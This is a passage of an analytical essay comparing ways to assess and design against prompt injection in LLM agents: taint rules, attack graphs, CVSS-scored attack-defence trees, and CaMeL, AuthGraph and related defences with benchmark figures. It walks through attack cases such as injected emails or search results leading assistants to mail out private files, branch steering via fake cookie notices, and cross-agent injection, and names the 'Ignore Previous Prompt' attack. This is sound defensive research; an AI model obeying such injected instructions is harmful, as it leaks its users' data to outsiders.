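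An analyst could use such differences to make the taint rule more selective, but the right choice depends on the attacker's goal. A summary seldom ends up as a command, but in the trip planner the attacker needs only a summary that recommends the wrong bar.

A text can also influence what an agent does without the agent repeating any of it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious search result that contains a false company procedure. After reading it, the agent sends its research to an outside address instead of running the usual next step. To detect this, the paper's system, NeuroTaint, examines a log of the run, replaces the suspicious text with neutral text, and checks whether the agent would still have made the tool call.

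The NeuroTaint paper also reports that labels on paths produce false alarms. Any agent that reads web pages and then writes a report has a path from the web to the report, whether or not anything harmful travels along it. On the paper's own set of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on F1, a measure that combines missed flows and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. FIDES, an earlier system that tracks such labels, scored 0.522. But NeuroTaint needs the log of a finished run, so it can't replace the taint rule in a graph that an analyst draws beforehand.

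Reducing the risk by a fixed amount at each relay wouldn't work well either. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) reports risk scores measured at successive points inside an agent system. Indirect attacks became weaker as they passed through the system, but the intermediate steps gave no protection against most harmful requests that users made directly.

### Where the facts would come from

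Someone also has to describe the application for the rules to work. According to *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), logical attack graphs have always relied on structured facts and rules, and experts have usually had to write the rules by hand.

A program could extract some of the facts about agents from source code. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) analyzed 67 public repositories of agent software in about 51 minutes and found 23,866 operations that could matter for security, such as running commands or writing files. It found evidence that input from an agent or another outside source could affect 41% of these operations, and it found a possible safeguard for 13%.

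Cui uses three tools that contain the same command to show why the list of operations isn't enough. The first tool passes the agent's input to the command. The second overwrites the input with a fixed value first, so an attacker can't affect it. The third checks the input against a list of permitted values. ATAG could record that check only as a guardrail on the entire agent, and its facts can't represent the overwritten input.

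Cui also assembled 22 cases with evidence from attempts to reproduce the behavior. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards protected the other 20. The sample wasn't random, so it doesn't show how many agent tools are vulnerable. But an attack graph that treated every risky operation as a successful step would have been wrong in most of these cases. The analysis also can't determine which account a tool will use once a company installs it, so an analyst would have to get that from a permission graph such as BloodHound's.

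### How well tested are ATAG's rules?

Gandhi and colleagues concluded that ATAG had captured all the vulnerabilities and attack paths they demonstrated. They carried out the attacks on working applications they had built, so the paths are possible in practice. But the same team chose the applications, devised the attacks and wrote the rules, and rules written to describe a known attack can be expected to find it. In the 2025 paper, they didn't count false paths or missed attacks, and they left larger applications to future work. The version published in June 2026 has three case-study applications instead of two.

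Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on agent security in *LLM agents security duality* and judged work on risks from interactions between agents largely exploratory. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent systems, proposes judging evaluations by whether they verify the effect on the whole system. ATAG's team verified such effects for its own attacks, but not for modified versions of the applications, such as one with a relay.

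The best guide to what a larger test might find is a study that used MulVAL for a different purpose. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, generated attack graphs to guide an AI agent in attacking 54 practice websites, all ordinary web applications with known vulnerabilities. Scanners supplied the facts, and an LLM helped write the rules, which the researchers partly checked by hand.

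For every website, the engine produced at least one graph that reached the attacker's goal. But on average the paths included only 53.7% of the types of vulnerability the attacker needed, and they included all of them for just 28 of the 54 websites. On average, 83.9% of the paths were unrelated to the known vulnerabilities. Some of those may have been real alternative routes, but an administrator would still have had to check them. The whole process was fast, taking a median of 24.9 seconds.

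All 54 graphs would have passed a test that checked only whether the engine found a path to the goal, which is essentially how ATAG's team tested its rules. To measure how often the rules are wrong, someone outside that team would have to choose the applications and include some that resist the attacks.

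## Do attack-defence trees with standard severity scores work better?

ATAG needs a fairly complete application to describe. Changes are easiest to make during design, when a team may not yet have chosen a model or decided which agents will exchange data. At that stage, the team can already draw an attack tree, an older kind of diagram that Bruce Schneier, a co-author of *The Promptware Kill Chain*, popularized in 1999. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the root and breaks it into sub-goals until each leaf is a single step. An attack-defence tree also attaches defences to the steps they make harder.

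### From a goal down to its steps

Three connectors join the steps. Under OR, any one branch is enough. Under AND, the attacker needs every branch, in any order. Under an ordered AND, the attacker needs them all in sequence. A small tree for the price plan could look like this:

```
Outsider obtains the price plan                     [OR]
|
+-- Log in as the sales manager                     [ordered AND]
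|     1. Steal her password
|     2. Log in with it        <- defence: second login factor
|
+-- Get her assistant to mail the plan              [ordered AND]
      1. The assistant has the means                [AND]
           - it can search her files
           - it can send mail  <- defence: she approves attachments
      2. The outsider's email enters the context
      3. The model follows it
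```

MulVAL's graphs also contain ANDs and ORs, but its engine derives them from facts about machines, connections and flaws. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, point out that such facts are often available only late in development or after deployment. An attack-defence tree can be drawn earlier, because a leaf such as "steal her password" needs no host name or port number. But a tree, unlike MulVAL's graph, contains only the attacks its author thought of.

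### The standard severity score

To compare branches, the analyst needs a number for each leaf. Nagaraja and Bahsi take these numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard severity scale, which the non-profit FIRST maintains. The base score runs from 0 to 10 and describes the qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users' environments, according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide*.

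Part of the base score is exploitability, *E*, which measures how easily an attacker can use the flaw. In version 3.1 the formula is

*E* = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

| Factor | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | From 0.85 (anywhere on the network) down to about 0.2 (physical contact) |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
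| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else must act, for example by clicking a link | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The other part is impact. If *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56, then

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)].

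NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* defines the base score as the sum of the two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. The values and formulas differ slightly for flaws whose effects spread beyond the vulnerable system's security domain. No factor measures how often an attack succeeds.

### Can CVSS tell attacks on LLMs apart?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, used CVSS and three other systems to score 56 published attacks on LLMs. The attacks were of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and poisoned training data, with eight attacks of each type. Three AI services (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) rated each attack, and the researchers checked the reasoning and averaged the ratings.

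Only attack complexity varied much among the factors. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and most attacks needed no privileges and no user action. Another system, SSVC, recommends how urgently to respond instead of giving a number, and it put 47 of the 56 attacks in its most urgent category. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that LLMs need their own measures, which could include success rates.

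Their method may have produced some of this uniformity. Averaging three ratings pulls the result towards the middle, and the researchers noticed that the models sometimes repeated scores from one attack to the next. They checked the method on nine older software flaws, and the models reproduced the official CVSS ratings for seven. But those ratings were public, so the models could have seen them in training.

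The final CVSS scores also varied more than the individual factors suggest. The eight prompt injections scored between 5.9 and 9.3. Four of the published jailbreak scores don't match their factors. The formula gives 7.5 for one attack listed at 7.1, 5.8 for two listed at 7.2, and 3.7 for one listed at 5.4, so the true spread is wider. The variation isn't much help in setting priorities, though. Attacks that reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data average about 8.2 and prompt injections average 7.1, but few companies with an office assistant would want to address the training-data attacks first.

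### Scoring the whole path

Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the scores become informative when an analyst combines them along whole paths through a system. Their example is a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. An agent called the orchestrator plans the work, consults health records, and calls outside tools such as a translator.

The researchers draw one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access to those records. The threats, taken from their earlier analysis of the same system, include ordinary break-ins, prompt injection, and attacks on the model itself. Security staff and machine-learning engineers can therefore discuss all of them in one diagram.

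Each path has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, followed by an execution step. The scoring works like this:

1. For each leaf, find a published CVE record that uses the same technique and copy its four exploitability factors. If several records fit, use the most exploitable. If none fits, adapt the factors from a similar flaw.
2. At an OR, take the maximum, because the attacker will choose the easiest way.
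3. At an AND or an ordered AND, take the minimum, because the hardest step limits the attacker.
4. Before scoring the execution step, replace its attack complexity with the one most of the preconditions have. A tie counts as high.
5. Add the impact once, at the goal.

Rule 5 makes sense because the same stolen session might lead to a wrong prescription or a leaked record, and because a long path would count the harm several times if each step carried its own impact. Rule 4 assumes that a fragile foothold, such as one that depends on rare timing, also makes the next step harder.

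### The prompt-injection branch

In the tree for medical procedures, an attacker must first gain control over what reaches the model. There are five ways to do it.

| Precondition | Representative CVE | Complexity | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's account | CVE-2025-22222 | Low | 2.84 |
| Infect a user's machine | CVE-2025-22457 and two others | Low | 3.89 |
| Be an authorized user with bad intentions | CVE-2025-42957 | Low | 2.84 |
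| Steal a session or API key | CVE-2024-12012 | Low | 2.07 |
| Intercept the web session | CVE-2024-50691 | High | 2.22 |

The maximum is 3.89, and four of the five have low complexity, so the execution step gets low complexity too. That step is the injection itself, either direct (CVE-2024-5184) or indirect (CVE-2025-46059). Both work over the network and need no privileges and no action by a user, so

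*E* = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

The path's exploitability is the smaller of two values, which are both 3.89 here. Nagaraja and Bahsi count the harm as a high impact on integrity alone, which adds 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. The total of about 7.48 rounds up to 7.5, which is "high" on the CVSS scale.

In the table, infecting a clinician's computer oddly scores as easier than typing a malicious prompt as an authorized user, because CVSS counts the user's account as a privilege the attacker must already have. For a hospital whose assistant is open to thousands of patients, the reverse ranking is surely more accurate.

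### What the defences achieved

Nagaraja and Bahsi represent each defence as a change to one or more factors. Multi-factor login, for example, raises the privileges required from low to high. They also rate each defence's cost from 1, a minor change by one engineer, to 4, an organization-wide programme. They compared four sets of defences for the prompt-injection branch.

| Defences | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Base score | Cost levels |
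|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Protect users' machines | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Add guardrails to prompts only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting the machines achieves little because the attacker can hijack an account instead. Human approval of high-impact actions, the only defence at level 4, doesn't lower the score once the company has hardened the preconditions, because the preconditions already limit the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this result useful because it can help a company avoid paying twice for the same reduction, but they still recommend approval as a last safeguard.

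The cost levels rank individual defences and can't be added to give a total cost, so they don't show which set of defences is the best value. Protecting the machines takes one defence at level 3. Hardening all five preconditions takes six defences, including that one, but its cost range of 2–3 makes it look no more expensive.

The reductions are assumptions, because Nagaraja and Bahsi didn't attack a running system to measure them. Raising complexity from low to high always cuts exploitability by 43%, while requiring a person's action cuts it by 27%. By their rules, rewriting incoming text to break up unusual patterns would therefore lower this branch's score to 5.9 by itself, and human approval alone would lower it only to 6.5. But rewriting probably wouldn't remove the false claims of permission that fooled Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's assistant, whereas a manager who saw the attachment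 and the address could refuse to send the attachment.

Hardening the preconditions leaves a bigger gap. The tree puts indirect injection behind the same five preconditions, but an outsider who plants instructions in a medical reference site needs no account, infected machine or stolen key. The companion study *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) gives indirect injection a different precondition, that the system uses outside content without cleaning it. If indirect injection had its own branch with that precondition, none of the six defences would block it, and its execution step would still score 3.89. The price-plan email would get past them in the same way.

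### Does combining the scores add information?

Across the three trees, 13 of the 15 branches score 7.5, and the other two score 6.5 and 5.9. The 15 branches have three different scores, whereas Mansour Bahar and Wazan's eight separate prompt injections had six. One of the eight, a direct injection called "Ignore Previous Prompt", had the same factors as the healthcare branch and also scored 7.5. Combining it with five preconditions left its score unchanged.

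This follows because a maximum or minimum always equals one of its inputs, so neither can separate branches whose leaves have the same scores. The majority rule can change a leaf's score, but only by switching its complexity between two fixed values.

An exploitability score of 3.89 is also the highest the formula allows. Any flaw that is easy to exploit over the network, without privileges or a user's help, gets this score, which is why infecting a computer and injecting a prompt score the same. When several CVE records match a leaf, the analyst uses the worst one, which makes the leaf even more likely to get the maximum.

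Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge the clustering and attribute it to studying systems that attackers can reach over the network, with one serious type of harm per goal and no defences yet in place. This fits the purpose of a base score, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes as a reasonable worst case in an unmitigated environment. Nagaraja and Bahsi add that equal scores don't make two risks equivalent, and that the trees still show where each one arises. This is a good argument for the trees, but it also implies that the scores do little to distinguish the risks.

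Their companion study, which does not use CVSS, separates the branches better. In it, they judged likelihood from 1 to 5, based on how much technical skill and clinical knowledge an attacker would need.

| Branch | Judged likelihood | CVSS exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 3.89 |
| Mismanaged LLM sessions | 3–4 | 3.89 |
| Orchestration errors | 2–3 | 3.89 |
| Model tampering | 2–3 | 3.89 |
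| Intercepted web session | 3 | 2.22 |

The researchers made these judgements themselves and had yet to check them with outside experts. Even so, the judgements distinguish typing a prompt from gaining access to a model's weights, which the CVSS figures don't. The two methods also give different results for interception, which CVSS rates as the hardest of the five attacks.

Path length doesn't affect the CVSS score either. If every step scores 3.89, a path with ten steps scores the same as a path with one. An attacker who must get a model to obey at each step is usually less likely to succeed on the longer path.

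One advantage of taking the minimum over ATAG's multiplication is that a step counts only once, even if it appears several times in the calculation. If the scores were probabilities, the minimum would also be an upper limit for an AND, however the steps were correlated. The maximum would not be an upper limit for an OR. For the fifty assistants with a 2% chance each, it would give 2%, but the combined probability could be as high as 100%.

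Nagaraja and Bahsi hope that the newer CVSS 4.0, which has more detailed factors, will separate the attacks better, and they expect the conversion to require only replacing the weights. But according to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), version 4.0 bases its scores on groups of factor combinations that experts ranked by comparison. Since it doesn't multiply four weights together, the framework would need a new way to score a leaf.

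### When an extra way in lowers the score

Nagaraja and Bahsi give more weight to how much a defence changes a path's score than to the score itself, and the majority rule can distort that change.

Suppose the hospital has protected its users' machines, which brings the prompt-injection branch down to 6.5. Three of the five preconditions now have low complexity and two have high. An analyst then discovers a sixth way in, through the hospital's network equipment, which is difficult and has high complexity. The attacker has lost nothing and gained an option, but the score falls:

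| | Five ways in | Six ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high complexity | 3 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Complexity given to the execution step | Low | High |
| Best precondition | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Execution step | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Path | 2.84 | 2.22 |
| Base score | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The paper calls it conservative to count a tie as high complexity. In risk assessment, "conservative" normally means erring towards overstating risk, but high complexity makes the risk look smaller.

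The same thing happens in the paper's example of a defence, where an attacker has two easy ways in and the company makes one of them harder. The tie between one easy way and one hard way gives the execution step high complexity, which lowers the step's exploitability from 2.84 to 1.62. But an attacker who uses the easy way has the same chance of manipulating the model as before.

A small change would fix this. The analyst could score the execution step separately for each precondition *pᵢ*, using that precondition's own complexity, and then take the best path:

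*E*(path) = maxᵢ min(*E*(*pᵢ*), *E*(*V* after *pᵢ*)),

where *V* is the execution step. An extra way in could then raise the score or leave it alone, but never lower it. In the hospital example, the branch would stay at 6.5 after the analyst found the sixth way in. The undefended branch would still score 7.5, because its easiest precondition and the injection that follows are both at the formula's ceiling.

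## Can a system be designed so that the graph need not predict the model?

In every version of the price-plan attack so far, one step depends on whether the model follows the outsider's text. A designer can instead assume that it will, and limit what the model's output can cause. The attack graph then depends on which data can reach which tool call, which an analyst can determine by reading the program.

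The approach comes from information-flow control, which researchers developed for ordinary software in the 1970s. A system labels data as untrusted or secret, much like the taint in the file-redaction example, and blocks operations that aren't allowed on data with those labels. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that, for agents, the aim is to keep untrusted data from influencing tool calls and memory without authorization. The system can do this without recognizing malicious sentences.

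### The office assistant with a fixed plan

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a design Willison had proposed two years earlier, which splits an assistant between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and plans the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass on without reading their contents.

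When the sales manager asks for a summary of her new mail, the privileged model plans to fetch the mail, have the quarantined model summarize it, and show her the result. The application fetches the outsider's email only after the privileged model has made this plan.

| Edge in the attack graph | Original assistant | Assistant with a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's email → a model's context | Yes | Yes |
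| Email's text → choice of the next tool call | Yes | No |
| Assistant → search for the price plan | Yes | No, the plan contains no search |
| Assistant → mail to an outside address | Yes | No, the plan sends nothing |
| Email's text → the summary the manager reads | Yes | Yes |

Even if the quarantined model follows the instructions in the email every time, it can only change the text of the summary, so the attacker no longer has a route to the price plan, whatever the attack success rate.

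Suppose the manager instead asks the assistant to send a supplier the file he asked for in his email this morning. The plan now has to search and send, and both the file name and the address come from the email. An outsider posing as the supplier can ask for the price plan and give an outside address, and the assistant will leak the file by carrying out its plan exactly as written. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in Willison's design and proposed a fix called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning".

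### How CaMeL works

The DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps the two models and adds tags and policies. CaMeL handles a request in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a plan, a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan, calling tools and the quarantined model where the program requires it.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
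4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

For the supplier's request, the plan could look like this:

```
email    = get_last_email()
address  = quarantined_model("Find the reply address", email)
filename = quarantined_model("Find the name of the file", email)
file     = search_files(filename)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
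```

Both `address` and `filename` inherit the email's untrusted tag. If the policy allows mail only to trusted addresses, the application can refuse to send the file or ask the manager first. Another policy could check who may read the attachment, so an internal price plan never goes to an outside address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this approach with a sandbox, which doesn't stop an injected prompt from sending sensitive data through a mail channel the company permits.

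What remains of the attack graph fits in one rule:

```
outsiderControls(Tool, Argument) :-
    planCalls(Plan, Tool),
    derivedFrom(Plan, Tool, Argument, Source),
    outsiderCanWrite(Source),
    policyAllows(Tool, Argument, Source).
```

No condition includes the model's version or how often it obeys. But the privileged model writes a new plan for each request, so nobody can list the `planCalls` facts in advance. An analyst who wants a graph beforehand has to rely on policies that apply to every plan.

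*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL's tags mathematically and argues that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted. But its email example shows how much depends on the policy. The policy checks the subject and body but not the recipient address, so an address that the quarantined model extracted from an untrusted email gets through even though the labels are correct.

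### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack scenarios, while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests also found that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but not that it completed a comparable share of tasks. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks.

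| Test | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 0% | 53% | 79% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 48% | 73% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% |

CaMeL also took 49 seconds per task on AgentDojo, compared with 5.3 for the undefended agent. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Both teams were presenting rivals to CaMeL, and the *SecureClaw* team had to adapt CaMeL's code to its test setup, so these figures may make CaMeL look somewhat worse than it is.

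CaMeL loses some performance because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it knows what the output looks like. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, therefore added a full description of each tool's output format. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL still lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners seem to reduce the loss.

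Testing against a fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite attacks using only feedback on which ones succeeded. The PIGuard filter blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o mini agent, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Some defences that restrict the agent's actions held up better, as one would expect if they don't depend on the attack's wording.

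### Checking every branch before the plan runs

CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, while the plan is running. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give an example of a rule that can't be checked this way because no single call violates it: a security team's assistant must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes.

Their extension translates the plan into a graph of states and gives it to a model checker before any tool runs. One of its policies is

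AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "in every state on every path". The formula therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If a path violates the policy, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan.

This is close to what Sheyner's group did with networks, but a short program has far fewer states. The translation allows a loop to run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans, but it still covers possible violations.

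Checking every path is useful because an attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Because the planner has no access to the screen, its plans have to cover many possibilities. They averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

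In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan already includes a step to close such notices, so the agent clicks on the fake one and opens the attacker's website. A policy on the click wouldn't help much, because the click's coordinates don't show whether it closes a notice or opens a malicious page.

### When one protected agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes data to another. They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator treated the records as untrusted data but put the summary into its message to a notification agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so its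 privileged model read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

The researchers prove that in any system where agents call one another as tools, some request will let untrusted data change an agent's plan if any tool returns untrusted data and agents can pass one tool's result to another.

Their repair divides each inter-agent message into trusted instructions and variables that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repair.

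Every attack that got past the separate CaMeLs crossed a boundary between agents, which supports the researchers' explanation. But the researchers ran these tests without data policies, so the last figure doesn't cover attacks in which an outsider changes only an address or a file name.

### Comparing what the agent did with what the user authorized

AuthGraph, a system Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, lets the agent read untrusted text and choose its tools as usual. It then compares a graph of how information led to each of the agent's actions with a graph of what the user authorized.

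In the main example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation and book a flight and a hotel. A hotel listing contains an instruction to use the flight code EVIL-123. The graph of the agent's actions has four types of node.

| Node type | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A trusted instruction from the user | "Book a flight and hotel" |
| Observation | An untrusted result from a tool | The hotel search results |
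| Decision | A tool or value the agent chose | EVIL-123 as the flight code |
| Intermediate | A product of the agent's reasoning | The code extracted from the listing |

A separate planner builds the authorization graph using only the user's request and the list of tools, so no hotel listing can influence it. This graph lists the expected tool calls in order and the permitted source of each important value. In this example, the flight code must come from the flight search.

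A checker goes through the agent's calls in order. Once the agent has completed the authorized steps, ordinary code blocks any further call to a tool outside the authorized set. If an unexpected tool appears earlier, a model judges whether it is a harmless extra step. For authorized tools, the checker looks for each value in the results of that value's permitted source. If it can't find an exact match, it asks a model.

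This would stop the original price-plan attack without relying on a model's judgment. A request to summarize mail authorizes only reading mail, so the code would block the file search that follows.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 40% to 1%, while task completion fell only from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and task completion from 53% to 51%. With GPT-4o mini, task completion on AgentDyn fell more, from 50% to 37%. Removing any one of the three checks raised attack success on AgentDojo to between 12% and 21%.

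These utility figures are better than CaMeL's, but AuthGraph still depends on a model's judgment. The published instructions seem to allow the attack in the flight example. They tell the checking model to reject a value only if it can quote, from the permitted source's results, an injected sentence calling for that value. The sentence about EVIL-123 is in the hotel results, which the model doesn't receive for this check, so it should accept the code if it follows the instructions.

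Wang and colleagues acknowledge other failures. An attacker who corrupts the flight search itself can supply a bad code from the permitted source. The model that builds the graph of the agent's actions may attribute a value to the wrong source. The design also doesn't track information passed between agents. When a task requires new plans along the way, an attacker may misuse the tools authorized for those plans.

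Wang and colleagues also exclude some attacks from their results. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite Alice, whose address is in a certain file, to a code repository. If an attacker has replaced the address, the agent invites the attacker using the expected tool and the expected source. Wang and colleagues left out two such successes found in 60 samples, arguing that the user chose to trust the file. That definition of authorization is consistent, but the attacker still gains access to the repository.

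### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) proposes defining what an injection adds by comparing an agent with a reference agent. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text.

Suppose an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who emails it an instruction to send the calendar gains nothing, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same reply. If the attacker's email instead gets the assistant to include a password-reset code, the injection has revealed something that the reference agent would never reveal.

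Formally, a leak is a pair of runs with different secrets in which the attacker sends the same content but sees different results. An agent is relatively secure if, for every leak it has, the reference agent also has a leak between the same two secrets. The attacker may need to send the reference agent different content, such as a genuine meeting request. When the manager asks only for a summary, the reference agent sends nothing, so an assistant that mails out the price plan is not relatively secure.

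Dongol's main theorem is about a fence, which is a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the fence withdraws every tool that an injection can call and never returns them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The monitor denies each injected call with no visible effect, so the attacker sees the same messages that the reference agent would send. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call, and that the moment when the model follows the injection doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.

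If the agent reads the email before the monitor withdraws the mail tool, an injected call can run before the tool is gone. A monotonic attack graph can't distinguish this order from the reverse.

Dongol used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to prove verdicts on 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and six depend on further conditions, though several of the "secure" verdicts cover only one particular attack. These examples show how common defences fare against a model that may obey anything:

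| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text and asking the model not to obey it | Leaks | Nothing forces the model to respect the marks |
| CaMeL-style tags on private data | Secure if refusals stay hidden | The monitor refuses every message containing private data, even an honest reply |
| The same tags, with a plan that branches on an untrusted answer | Leaks | The choice between two harmless messages can reveal private data |
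| User approves the next use of the mail tool | Leaks | The injected call can use the approval first |
| User approves one exact message | Secure apart from timing | Only the approved message can go out |
| At most one outgoing message | Depends on order | It is secure if the plan sends its message before reading the email |

The table models CaMeL's normal mode. A strict mode also tags values with the conditions that led to them, which should close the branching leak, but Dongol leaves the proof to later work.

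The definition also has gaps. It covers only leaks, so a system can count as secure even if an injection deletes the manager's files without revealing anything. It requires a plan fixed in advance, which excludes the office assistant in its original form. And if the reference agent lets an attacker test one guess at a secret, a system can count as secure even when an injection reveals the whole secret. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this case.

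### False summaries and open-ended requests

An outsider can still deceive the manager even when the plan is secure. The email might get the quarantined model to report that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the manager might then pay the wrong person, even though every tool call matched the plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a similar example, in which injected text in a calendar can change the content of an email to John but can't change the plan to send it.

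Someone also has to write the policies. In the supplier example, the company must record that outsiders may not read the price plan and keep such records up to date. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this burden, as Willison reports, and warn that people who receive too many approval requests may start accepting them all.

A request such as "deal with whatever this morning's emails ask for" is harder to handle, because the emails determine the actions and the privileged model therefore can't plan them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, argue that existing benchmarks largely omit such tasks and so overestimate the usefulness of defences that isolate untrusted text. CaMeL's zero completion rate on AgentDyn fits this criticism.

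Attackers also do best on these requests. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action than when the user named the action and left only its details open. The manager could approve each exact call for such requests, but she would still have to tell the real auditor from the fake one.
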